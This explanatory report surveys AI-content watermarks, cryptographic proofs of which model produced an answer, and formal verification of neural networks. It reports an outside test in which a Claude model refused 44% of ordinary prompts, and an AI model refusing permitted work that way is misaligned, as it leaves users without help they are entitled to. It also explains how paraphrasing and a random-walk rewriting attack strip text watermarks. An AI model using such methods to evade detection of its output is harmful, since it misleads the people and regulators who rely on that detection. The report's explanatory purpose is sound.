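Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in *Nature* in 2024, chooses words by a knockout tournament. The software draws several candidates from the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed, such as "overcast", "grey", "grey" and "windy". For each round, it uses the key and the preceding tokens to give every word a score of 0 or 1, and the higher score wins each match. If "grey" and "windy" score 1 in the first round and "overcast" scores 0, then "grey" beats "overcast", and a coin flip decides between the other "grey" and "windy". If "windy" survives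 and scores higher in the second round, it becomes the next word. The basic detector recomputes the scores and checks whether their average is unusually high.

To test whether watermarking affected quality, Google served a watermarked model to a portion of Gemini's traffic and compared its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for the ordinary model. Across nearly 20 million responses it found no statistically significant difference, and human raters who compared answers side by side in a separate study saw none either. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, add that the trial used a setting that leaves each single response's probabilities unchanged, so equal ratings were expected. The trial is good evidence that the software worked as designed at a large scale, but it did not test whether watermarks reduce deception.

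Nemecek and colleagues ran their own test of the public version on two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. On prose, the watermark made no more difference than changing the random seed. On 364 programming problems, the share of correct programs fell from 63.8% to 60.7% for Llama and did not fall for Gemma.

Detection was a bigger problem than quality. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unwatermarked texts, the detector caught 39% of watermarked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400 tokens. On code it did little better than guessing. More than a quarter of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark, so the detector could not distinguish them.

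OpenAI reports better figures for textGrain, the text watermark it introduced in October 2026. Its detector identified about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones at the same false-alarm target, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. It did substantially worse on mathematics. The two sets of results come from different models and texts, so they do not show which watermark is better.

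### False alarms with a fixed key

Even a 1% false alarm rate is high for some purposes. At that rate, a university that checks 10,000 honest essays would wrongly flag about 100 of them. The real rate can also be higher than the advertised one.

The usual proof of a false-alarm rate averages over all the keys a developer might have drawn, but the developer draws one and keeps it. If 90% of keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag a tenth of it, the average rate is 1%, but a developer who draws one of the bad keys will flag 10% of human writing. Dao and colleagues tried 1,000 keys per scheme on 12 collections of text. For both the green list and Aaronson's method, about 15% of keys had a false-alarm rate above 1.5% on the worst collection, against a target of 1%. Human texts share common phrases, and a key that happens to score those phrases highly will do so in every text that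 contains them.

No formula gives the false-alarm rate of SynthID's more elaborate detector, so someone has to set its threshold using a sample of unmarked text. When Dao and colleagues set the threshold on ordinary web pages and then tested the detector on Python code, it flagged over a third of the unmarked code on average. They believe Google uses this type of detector but could not confirm it. They also had to rebuild textGrain's detector from OpenAI's technical report.

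For schemes with a formula, a stricter threshold is a simple remedy. If a detector's average false-alarm rate over all keys is 0.0025%, then at most 0.5% of keys can have a rate above 0.5%, since otherwise the average would be higher. The chance of drawing one of these bad keys and the chance of a false alarm under a good key then add up to no more than 1%. On passages of 1,000 tokens, the stricter threshold reduced detection only slightly for most schemes. Detection with Aaronson's method fell from 98.6% to 95.3%, for example, and textGrain stayed at 99.9%. The reduction is larger for short passages.

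### What removes a watermark

A text watermark survives copying and pasting and a few corrections. Paraphrasing by a second model weakens it substantially, and translation removes it. OpenAI's figure is a 17% detection rate after a quarter of the words are changed, according to the title of Rijo's article.

The drop is so steep because both textGrain and SynthID-Text compute their random numbers from the four preceding tokens, so a token counts towards the watermark only if it and the four before it are unchanged. If an editor replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, a rough calculation gives 0.75⁵, or about 24%, as the share that still counts. With a shorter context, more of the watermark would survive editing, but Dao and colleagues found that it also produces more bad keys.

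Many image generators start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. Tree-Ring, a research scheme, watermarks the image by hiding a pattern in that starting noise. Google's SynthID adds a faint signal to the pixels of an image, the frames of a video or the waveform of a recording. According to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026), the signal should remain readable after cropping, compression or a screenshot. SynthID therefore complements C2PA, whose signed record usually disappears in those cases.

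### The impossibility theorem

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, strong watermarks are impossible for text, images or any other content. They call a watermark "strong" if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without badly damaging the content.

The attacker needs a way to judge whether an output is still good and a way to make small random changes that often preserve its quality. They make a change, keep it if the result is good, and repeat. After enough changes, the output is close to a random pick from all the good answers to the prompt. A detector with few false alarms flags few of those answers, so it will probably miss this one. The attacker needs neither the key nor knowledge of the scheme. Zhang and colleagues used the attack to remove three text watermarks, including the green list, as well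 as watermarks on images, with only minor loss of quality. They expect both requirements to become easier to meet as models improve.

Defenders of watermarks mostly accept the theorem but dispute how much it matters. Most people who pass on generated text are not attackers and will never run hundreds of rewrites. Nemecek and colleagues add that the theorem rules out an inescapable watermark but does not show that watermarks are useless. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says that once someone has replaced every word, it is arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. That seems right if a person rewrote the text, but it is a poor answer if another model did.

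People disagree about the usefulness of watermarks because they have different threat models in mind. Watermarks can help with careless or casual use, such as a student who pastes in an answer or a website that republishes generated articles. They offer little protection against an organised disinformation campaign, which could remove the watermark or use an open model that doesn't add one.

### Who marks what in late 2026

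For years developers had a commercial reason to avoid text watermarks. OpenAI had built one but did not release it. In a survey the company ran in 2023, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use the product less if it had watermarks and a rival product did not. Willison (2024) concluded that watermarking was ineffective and put any company that tried it at a disadvantage.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has since changed the incentives by requiring providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, and fines reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

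On 10 June 2026 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. It accepts watermarks as one technique among several and commits signatories to providing a means of detection. About 190 organisations had signed it by August, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said that watermarks harm quality only in very short texts and that the threshold was set at 200 tokens (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). In the tests by Nemecek and colleagues, the public version of SynthID-Text missed most watermarked passages of that length.

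The three developers with the best-documented practice differ in what they mark and in who can check it.

| Company | Text | Images | Video and audio | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text in Gemini | SynthID | SynthID | Anyone, for images, video and audio |
| OpenAI | textGrain, for ChatGPT and Codex in the EU and as an option in the API | C2PA and SynthID | C2PA and a watermark on audio | Anyone, for images and audio; approved researchers and expert organisations, for text |
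| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text, worldwide | C2PA | Claude does not generate them | Anyone, for files; eligible organisations, for text |

Google opened its SynthID detector to the public in October 2026 and said that more than 180 billion items already carried SynthID watermarks (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026). The detector covers content from four companies, and Apple's models are to follow "soon" (Romero, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*, 2026).

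It is less clear how often people see the result. Instagram and TikTok label some AI content, but Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge told *Politico* that providers still need to work with platforms to make the marks visible. The AI Act separately requires people and companies that publish deepfakes and some kinds of AI-written text to disclose this to their audience. A provider's invisible watermark does not fulfil that duty for deepfakes, according to *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

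### The best proofs and the deployed schemes

No company is known to use the watermark of Christ, Gunn and Zamir, which has the strongest proof of any text watermark described here. The deployed schemes come from Aaronson's simpler idea and have much weaker proven guarantees. Research still tends to pursue efficiency and provable undetectability separately. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025), for example, presents one scheme that is efficient and another that is provably undetectable.

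The most likely explanation is that developers have little need for undetectability. They announce their watermarks publicly, and ordinary users can't notice the small regularities that the stronger proof rules out. Undetectability does make a watermark harder to forge, but developers worry more about edited text and false alarms, and the proof helps little with either.

Outsiders struggle to detect deployed watermarks, so for now the public mostly has to rely on what developers say they deploy. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, spent a week in September sending prompts to Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. A published test found nothing in ten configurations. A redesigned test found a shift in word choice that was absent from two Claude models then without watermarks. However, Fable had refused 44% of the requests in an uneven pattern, which broke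 the rules set in advance, and an unmarked open model showed a shift of the same size. When Anthropic later watermarked the other two Claude models, one of them developed a similar shift, which makes a watermark the likelier cause.

### Level of use and evidence of benefit

EU law requires machine-readable marking, which puts it on the fourth and highest step of the scale of use, but the law does not prescribe a particular scheme. SynthID, textGrain and C2PA signatures are all used in products. The provably undetectable watermark is still on the first step, which means it exists only in papers.

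The evidence that marking AI-generated content helps is weak. Published tests measure how often detectors find a mark and whether the mark harms quality. None of those covered here compares fraud, cheating or disinformation with and without marking. Pasquarelli points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know it is AI-generated, so visible labels probably change behaviour. That effect depends on platforms reading the marks and showing them to people.

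## Cryptographic proofs of which model produced an answer

People who send a question to a hosted model have to trust the provider's claim about which model produced the answer. Neither a signed record nor a watermark proves that claim.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) lists ways a provider could save money without anyone noticing. The provider could switch to a smaller model when its servers are busy, round the weights more coarsely, cut the hidden reasoning short or reuse an old answer to a similar question. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that outside evaluators can't confirm that the model they tested is the one the provider serves. A regulator who approves a model would have the same problem, as would an inspector under a future treaty. Access to the weights would help, but companies guard them closely.

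Inference means running a trained model to get an answer. "Provable inference" means attaching a cryptographic proof that a particular set of weights produced that answer. An engineer can specify this property exactly, unlike "the chatbot gives no help with a crime", because it concerns only arithmetic. The main obstacle has been the amount of computation needed to produce the proof.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

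The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the model's weights. It computes the fingerprint with a hash function, which turns any file into a short string. Nobody knows how to find two files for which the function gives the same string, so if the provider later switches to other weights, their fingerprint won't match the published one.

Many systems build the fingerprint as a tree. The provider cuts the weights into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. To show that a block belongs to the committed weights, the provider reveals the block and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. For a billion blocks, that takes only about 30 hashes.

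A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and, as *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) puts it, reveals no additional information. Here the statement is that a model whose weights match a given fingerprint produces a given answer from a given prompt, and the checker learns nothing else about the weights.

### The sumcheck protocol

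Most of a neural network's computation is adding up products. The sumcheck protocol, which dates from the early 1990s, lets a prover convince a verifier that a huge sum is correct without the verifier adding it up. The protocol is part of the theory of interactive proofs, which also gave rise to the safety method called debate.

Take the function g(x, y) = x + 2xy, and do all arithmetic modulo 13, keeping only the remainder after division by 13. The prover claims that g adds up to 4 over the four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1. (The four values are 0, 0, 1 and 3.)

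1. The prover adds up over y only, leaving x open, and sends the result, 4X. The verifier checks that its values at X = 0 and X = 1 add up to the claim: 0 + 4 = 4.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge, 5. At X = 5 the prover's line has the value 20, which is 7 modulo 13. The prover now has to show that g(5, y) adds up to 7 over y = 0 and y = 1.
3. The prover sends g(5, Y) = 5 + 10Y. The verifier checks that 5 + 15 = 20, which is 7.
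4. The verifier picks a second random challenge, 3. The new line gives 5 + 30 = 35, which is 9.
5. The verifier computes g(5, 3) directly and gets 5 + 30 = 35, which is also 9. Since 9 = 9, it accepts.

Suppose the prover falsely claims that the sum is 6. The honest message, 4X, would fail the first check, so the prover has to send a different line, such as 6X. Two different straight lines meet in at most one of the 13 possible points, and these two meet only at 0. After any other challenge, the prover has to defend a false claim about the smaller sum. If the challenge is 5, for example, it has to defend a total of 4 when the true total is 7. This requires another false message, which the last step exposes unless the next challenge happens to be the 1 value in 13 that hides it. A cheating prover therefore succeeds at most 2 times in 13.

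Real systems draw challenges from far larger sets. *Sable*, a proof system for language models (Solberg, 2026), uses a set with about 2¹²⁴ members, and the estimated error of the whole proof is 2⁻¹⁰³. The verifier also saves more work as the sum grows. For a function of 30 variables, the sum has more than a billion terms, but the verifier checks 30 short messages and evaluates the function once. That evaluation involves the weights, which the verifier may not have, so the prover supplies the value and evidence that it matches the commitment.

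Modular arithmetic can also let a false claim pass. In the example, a prover could claim a sum of 17 and pass every check, because 17 and 4 are equal modulo 13. Solberg therefore had to prove limits on the model's intermediate values so that none of them could wrap around. Steps that aren't sums of products, such as rounding, need another technique, in which the prover shows that each input and output appear together in a fixed table. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens contains about 108 billion of these lookups.

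A conversation with every user would be impractical, so the prover computes each challenge by hashing its own messages up to that point. It can't choose a message to suit the challenge, because changing the message changes the challenge. With only 13 possible challenges, it could try messages until one produced a challenge that suited it, which is another reason to use large numbers. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) explains that this step, called the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, produces a single file that anyone can check later.

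Cryptographers call such a proof a zkSNARK ("zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge") when it is short and hides the secret data. "Argument" means that the proof holds against provers with limited computing power, and "of knowledge" means that the prover must possess the weights. Sumcheck alone does not hide the secret data. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal a model's weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

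### From image classifiers to large language models

Early systems proved the output of small networks. In 2021, one of them, zkCNN, adapted the sumcheck protocol to convolutions, the main operation in image classifiers of the time. Later systems proved the output of language models. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues say their motive was that providers may deploy smaller models to cut costs and deceive their users.

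| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | One A100 GPU | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 124 million | 16-core CPU | 21.8 seconds, number of tokens not stated |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | One H100 GPU | 223 seconds for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |

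These times are hard to compare because the hardware, the models and the exact statements proved all differ. Some published numbers are also poorly documented. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* mentions a 2025 preprint that gives 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model on one processor core but does not describe its experimental setup.

According to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026), the only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, or 51 seconds per token. FlashProve takes less than a hundredth of a second per token. A startup called Attestable announced $20 million in seed funding in August 2026 to sell proofs of this kind, though noze reports that the company labels its own benchmarks as alpha results.

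### FlashProve

Anthropic released FlashProve as an open-source research prototype on 2 November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) has co-authors from EPFL and MIT, including Miranda Christ, who also co-developed the undetectable watermark described in the previous section.

FlashProve was tested on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with about 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a "mixture of experts", so each token passes through only a small part of the network, about 17 billion parameters. The computation needed for a proof grows with this smaller number. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives two other reasons for the speed and low hardware needs. FlashProve proves requests in batches after the model has answered them, and it loads the weights onto the GPU a little at a time from ordinary memory, so one 80-gigabyte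 H100 is enough. The machine also needs 24 processor cores and about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory.

A commitment to the weights takes about 39 minutes to make and covers about 16 million requests, after which the provider has to make a new one. With requests in batches of 24, the GPU processes about 110 tokens per second. A single request runs at only 17 tokens per second, so a full-length one takes about a minute. Each proof is 18.78 megabytes. A user can check it in about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one, without a GPU or the weights.

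Claude helped build the system. Because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team stated and proved the main security properties in Lean, a proof assistant. The properties are that an honest proof passes, that a false one almost never does, and that proofs do not reveal the weights. The team also wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean, which gave the same result as the fast C++ verifier on every test proof.

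Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the three versions of the system (the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code) match. Someone has to read the Lean statements and compare the versions by hand. The prover, the program that produces the proofs, is not formally verified. This matters less to users, since a faulty prover can't get a false proof past a correct verifier, but a faulty prover could leak the provider's weights.

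The prototype has other limits that a provider would notice at once:

- A request can have at most 1,024 tokens, which is too short for most professional uses of a language model.
- FlashProve replaces the model's usual arithmetic with whole numbers and tables, starting from a compressed 4-bit copy of the weights.
- By default, a proof checks one token, the one that the model rates most likely to follow the text so far. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard.
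- It does not check the random sampling of words. Solberg adds that a reply the provider has cut short passes as a shorter reply.

### The baseline for the overhead

Anthropic estimates that producing a proof takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model. The baseline is Maverick running on eight H100s with vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. The ratio was about 72 across the test runs and about 94 at the heaviest load, when ordinary serving is most efficient.

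Constantin calls this baseline "running the model normally", whereas Song says the comparison is with prefill, the stage in which a model reads all of its input text at once. Writing new text is slower because the model produces one token at a time. If the baseline is prefill alone, the overhead on a real conversation, which includes the slower writing stage, would be lower than 70.

Solberg's measurements show how much the choice of baseline matters. One of the Sable proofs takes 17 times as long as processing a prompt and generating a short answer, but 41 times as long as processing the prompt alone. Solberg's software is unusually slow at generating text with that model, which exaggerates the difference. For another model, the overhead is 50 when measured against Solberg's own serving software and about 90 against a faster program that rounds numbers differently. The faster program is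 the better baseline for a provider, because a provider that didn't produce proofs would use it.

The "110 tokens per second" counts every token the proof has to process, including the prompt, but by default the proof checks the choice of only one. Checking that a whole reply is authentic would therefore take much more GPU time than the headline speed suggests. An overhead of 70 to 95 fairly summarizes what Anthropic measured, but it doesn't apply to checking a typical chatbot answer, which the prototype can't yet do to the same standard.

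### Proving a stand-in for the model

Song's more basic objection is that FlashProve proves the output of a whole-number version of the model instead of the model the provider runs. Providers run their models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation, so the result can depend on the order in which a chip adds the numbers. That order changes with the hardware and with how many other requests the chip is handling. A proof needs a single correct result, which whole-number arithmetic gives in any order of addition.

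In Anthropic's tests, the stand-in's top choice of token differed from that of the original 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If each token of a 100-token reply had an independent 6.8% chance of differing, fewer than one in a thousand replies from the original model would match the stand-in throughout. A check that required every token to match would therefore reject nearly every provider that served the original model, which is probably why the setting for whole replies is looser.

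Solberg solves this by serving the whole-number model itself. Sable can then prove every token of a reply, including randomly sampled ones, and where the model stopped. This loses some accuracy. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5 32B scored 81.8%, compared with 83.2% for the original. A provider competing on benchmark scores would notice the difference, though most users might not.

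Song, an independent researcher, instead leaves the model unchanged and proves only a random sample of its calculations. Each sampled block must match its recorded inputs to within normal rounding error. If half of the blocks are wrong, the probability that 105 checks all miss them is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The method needs this many checks because a dishonest provider could secretly retry until it got a favourable sample. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, its chance of success would be below 2⁻⁴⁰.

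At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the work on every reply and still pass. Song accepts this weakness because the realistic ways of cheating, such as switching to a cheaper model, affect nearly all of the work. The prototype took 3,878 seconds for a full proof of a 152-token exchange with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the exchange itself. A later version took about 570 seconds with a larger GPU and fewer samples. Of the three designs, Sable seems closest to proving what a customer would want to know, but only for open models.

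### Cheaper ways to check

Developers can sign a model file the way C2PA software signs a picture, so that anyone who downloads it can check that it is the file the developer released. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, maintains a free tool for this. Signing works well for people who run the model themselves. It doesn't help someone who uses a model over the internet, because the provider could have a correctly signed file but use a different model to answer. A provider could also sign each answer, but Song points out that the signature would come from the party whose honesty is in question.

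Hardware attestation relies on chips that have a protected mode and a secret key that the manufacturer built in. When such a chip starts, it computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with that key. If the software also checks the fingerprint of the weights, a remote user has evidence of which model is running. The model still runs at close to its normal speed. According to Song, this works only on certain GPUs, and not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

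The user then has to trust the chip maker's keys, its firmware and the chip's ability to keep secrets from someone who measures its behaviour from outside. The smart cards in the first section leaked their secrets that way. The threat is also greater than in most uses of such chips, because the provider under suspicion often has the machine in its own building.

An auditor who has the weights can use the simpler method of running the model again and comparing the results. *TOPLOC* reduces the computing resources this takes by having the provider store a compact fingerprint of the network's internal values as it runs. In its tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms, on several types of GPU. But customers of a closed model don't have the weights, and often can't see the full prompt either.

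| Method | What it shows | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signed model file | The file is the one the developer released | The developer's key, and whoever runs the model |
| Hardware attestation | A particular chip loaded particular software | The chip maker, and the chip's resistance to tampering |
| Fingerprint or rerun | The answer fits the claimed model | A checker who has the weights |
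| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights lead to the answer, in whole-number arithmetic | The hash function and the verifier program |

For most purposes in 2026, attestation is the sensible choice. A proof takes much more computation, which is worthwhile only when the parties can't agree on a chip maker to trust, as might happen between rival governments.

### Inspections, and what a proof leaves open

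Anthropic suggests that proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development, for example by letting regulators confirm that a provider's chips are serving approved models. Because FlashProve can prove an answer after it was produced, an inspector could demand proofs for a random sample of past requests. Proving an answer takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as producing it, so proving one request in a thousand would add 7% to 9.5% to the provider's GPU time. If the provider had used a different model for 1% of requests, a random sample of 500 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

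This plan depends on reliable records of the requests. Honest proofs must also almost never fail, or a provider could blame each failure on rounding. The plan wouldn't reveal what the provider does with chips that aren't answering requests, such as training a banned model.

A proof of origin links an answer to a model's fingerprint, but it is not evidence that the model behaves well. FlashProve would produce an equally valid proof for a model that lies, gives instructions for a weapon or has a hidden backdoor, as long as the provider had committed to that model. If an evaluator has tested the model with the same fingerprint, the user can rely on those tests, but the proof does not make the tests any better. Changing the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, can also make the same weights behave very differently. Song's design therefore commits the provider to its hidden prompts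 as well as its weights, but it does not cover the results of outside tools that the model uses.

### Level of use and evidence of benefit

FlashProve is on the first step of the scale of use because it is a published prototype and no provider is known to attach its proofs to real answers. Sable and Song's system are also on the first step. Signed model files are at least on the second step, which is for maintained tools with outside users. Hardware attestation is on the third because manufacturers build it into chips they sell.

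There is no direct evidence yet that proofs of inference reduce harm or have changed a decision, and nobody has reported using one to catch a substituted model. The mathematical evidence is strong, but it supports only a narrow claim about which model produced an answer. The benefit depends on whether evaluators and regulators come to use that claim.

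## Formal verification of neural networks

Verification tools for neural networks try to prove properties of a model's behaviour, whereas the proofs in the previous section show only which model produced an answer. The user supplies a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and the tool tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the set. The set usually contains far more inputs than anyone could test.

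The most common condition is local robustness. Suppose an image classifier correctly labels a photograph as a cat. The set contains every picture that differs from the photograph by at most a small amount, ε, in each pixel value, and the condition is that the label stays "cat" throughout. Researchers study this property because changes too small for a person to notice can make a network give a different answer. (The section on adversarial training covers how developers train networks to resist such changes.)

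### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

Other conditions are specific to a task, such as that of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers stored its advice in a very large table, and researchers later trained 45 small neural networks as a compact replacement. Each network takes five numbers: the other aircraft's distance, direction, heading and speed, and the drone's own speed. It scores five possible instructions, such as a strong left turn or "clear of conflict", and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. A typical condition is that the network advises "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft is far enough away. This example comes from MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, a tutorial for the engineering software MATLAB.

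In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a verifier that they tested on networks with about 13,000 parameters and 300 ReLUs each. A ReLU is a unit that replaces a negative sum with zero. Without the ReLUs, each network would be a set of linear equations, which the long-established simplex method handles well. Reluplex extends that method by letting some units break the ReLU rule at first and then repairing them one at a time. If a unit keeps needing repair, Reluplex splits the problem into one case where the unit's sum is negative and one where it is positive, because the unit is linear in each case.

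The original runs took seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools each settled all 186 standard ACAS Xu problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem, proving the property in 139 and finding an input that breaks it in the other 47.

### Why the problem is hard

Each ReLU is either on or off, so 300 of them allow 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations. A good verifier rules out huge numbers of these at once, but no known method is fast on every network.

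Katz and colleagues proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Roughly, a verifier that was always fast would also give a fast method for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A 3-SAT puzzle lists clauses such as "a or b or not c" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if that clause fails and 0 if it holds. Other units penalise values between 0 and 1. For example, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only when x is 0 or 1. If the network adds up all the penalties, its output can reach zero only if the puzzle has a solution, so proving that the output always stays above zero also proves that the puzzle has no solution.

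*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes a benchmark of 100 networks built from 3-SAT problems. Its designer knows every answer in advance, so the benchmark can reveal bugs in the verifiers.

### A bound worked by hand

Most current tools compute bounds on the output instead of solving the equations exactly. For example, the task might be to prove that the small network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is at most 1.5 for all x from −1 to 1.

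The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks the lowest and highest value of each unit. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because the method treats the units as independent, though both depend on the same x and can't both be large.

Splitting the inputs at zero solves this. If x is between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is zero and ReLU(−x) is at most 1. If x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is zero and ReLU(x) is at most 1. The sum lies between 0 and 1 in both cases, which proves the claim.

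Linear bound propagation gets the same answer without a split. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and keeps the lines as formulas in x. Over this range, ReLU(x) is never above (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. When the tool adds these formulas, the x terms cancel, leaving an upper bound of 1.

For the lower limit, the tool can use any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1, since all such lines stay on or below a ReLU, but the choice of slopes affects how tight the limit is. A slope of 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second shows only that f is at least x, which could be −1. With equal slopes, the terms cancel and the limit is 0, the true minimum.

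Bounding each ReLU with straight lines does not always give a tight limit on the output. For x between −1 and 1, the network ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.5) rises to a peak of 0.5 and falls back to zero, but the best upper limit this method can give over the whole range is 0.75. Splitting the range at x = 0 lowers the limit to 0 on the left half and to 0.5, the true maximum, on the right.

### Branch and bound in α,β-CROWN

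The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these steps. CROWN is the method it uses to propagate linear bounds through a network. The α stands for the adjustable slopes of these bounds, which the tool tunes with gradient methods similar to those used in training. When the tool splits a problem, each part comes with an extra fact, such as that a particular unit's sum is positive. The β stands for the multipliers that bring these facts into the calculation.

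Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, outline the overall procedure, called branch and bound:

1. Start with the whole set of inputs and calculate a limit on the output.
2. If the limit proves the property, stop.
3. Otherwise split the set in two, and calculate a limit for each part.
4. Keep splitting the parts that remain unproved until the tool has proved them all or found a counterexample.

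The tool also searches for counterexamples and stops when it reaches its time limit. It can divide the problem into parts by splitting the range of an input, which works well for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, or by splitting on the state of a ReLU, which suits images with thousands of inputs. A graphics processor can handle many parts at once, and MathWorks' settings for ACAS Xu use batches of 1,000.

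SuperSimple, a deliberately simple competitor, uses the same kind of linear bounds but never splits. It proved only 54 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties in 2026, which shows how much the splitting helps.

Because the number of parts can double with each round of splitting, much current research is on reducing it. Zhou and colleagues cut the number of parts by up to 96% on one drone-control benchmark by reusing limits that earlier versions of the tool threw away. Davis (2026) reports that looking ahead before choosing where to split consistently increases speed.

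### VNN-COMP 2025

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew. The organisers ran the other seven teams' tools on rented machines of equal cost. Each of the 25 benchmarks was a group of related problems with time limits. Sixteen were in the regular track and nine in an extended track.

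A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earned none if it ran out of time, and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100.

| Tool, from first place to last | Score in the regular track (rounded, maximum 1,600) | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,567 | 2,575 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430 | 2,437 |
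| PyRAT | 1,228 | 2,092 |
| CORA | 987 | 1,872 |
| NNV | 796 | 1,101 |
| nnenum | 740 | 1,596 |
| SobolBox | 593 | 1,439 |

α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021. Its developers also proposed at least seven of the 2025 benchmarks, which may have given it some advantage, though it also did well on other teams' benchmarks.

### Counterexamples that failed on another machine

While preparing the 2025 results, the organisers noticed that some inputs made a network violate a property on one machine but not on another. Rounding varies with hardware, so an output that barely crosses a limit on one machine can stay inside it on another. The same variation makes it hard to prove which language model produced an answer.

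The organisers of VNN-COMP'25 published two rankings, one that allowed no error when checking counterexamples and one that allowed an error of one millionth. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that the tolerance only swapped fifth and sixth place.

The effect on individual benchmarks was much larger. On 200 problems about image classifiers, NNV reported 190 proofs and came first under the strict rule. But α,β-CROWN found 29 counterexamples on the same problems, so the two tools' results must have conflicted on at least 19 of them. With the tolerance, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong and its score on that benchmark fell to zero. For larger networks, NNV has a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain some of the conflicts.

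Another benchmark tested soundness, meaning that a method never declares a false claim proved. Each of its 50 problems contained a deliberately hidden counterexample, so any reported proof probably resulted from a bug. CORA reported 18 proofs and NeuralSAT reported 12.

For 2026, the competition's organisers specified which software checks counterexamples and required the input to meet its limits exactly. If the output misses the required violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets points, but the result can't count against another tool's proof. These rules are a sensible compromise for a competition, but they don't establish whether a proof holds on the chip in an engineer's product.

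*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing techniques for verifying networks cannot rule out faults in the software that runs them. It provides 912 test problems written in C, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. Some tools already allow for rounding, including PyRAT when it runs on an ordinary processor. Verifiers can also have bugs, so Desmartin, Isac and colleagues use a separate program to check the proofs produced by the verifier Marabou. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require checkable proofs from every tool.

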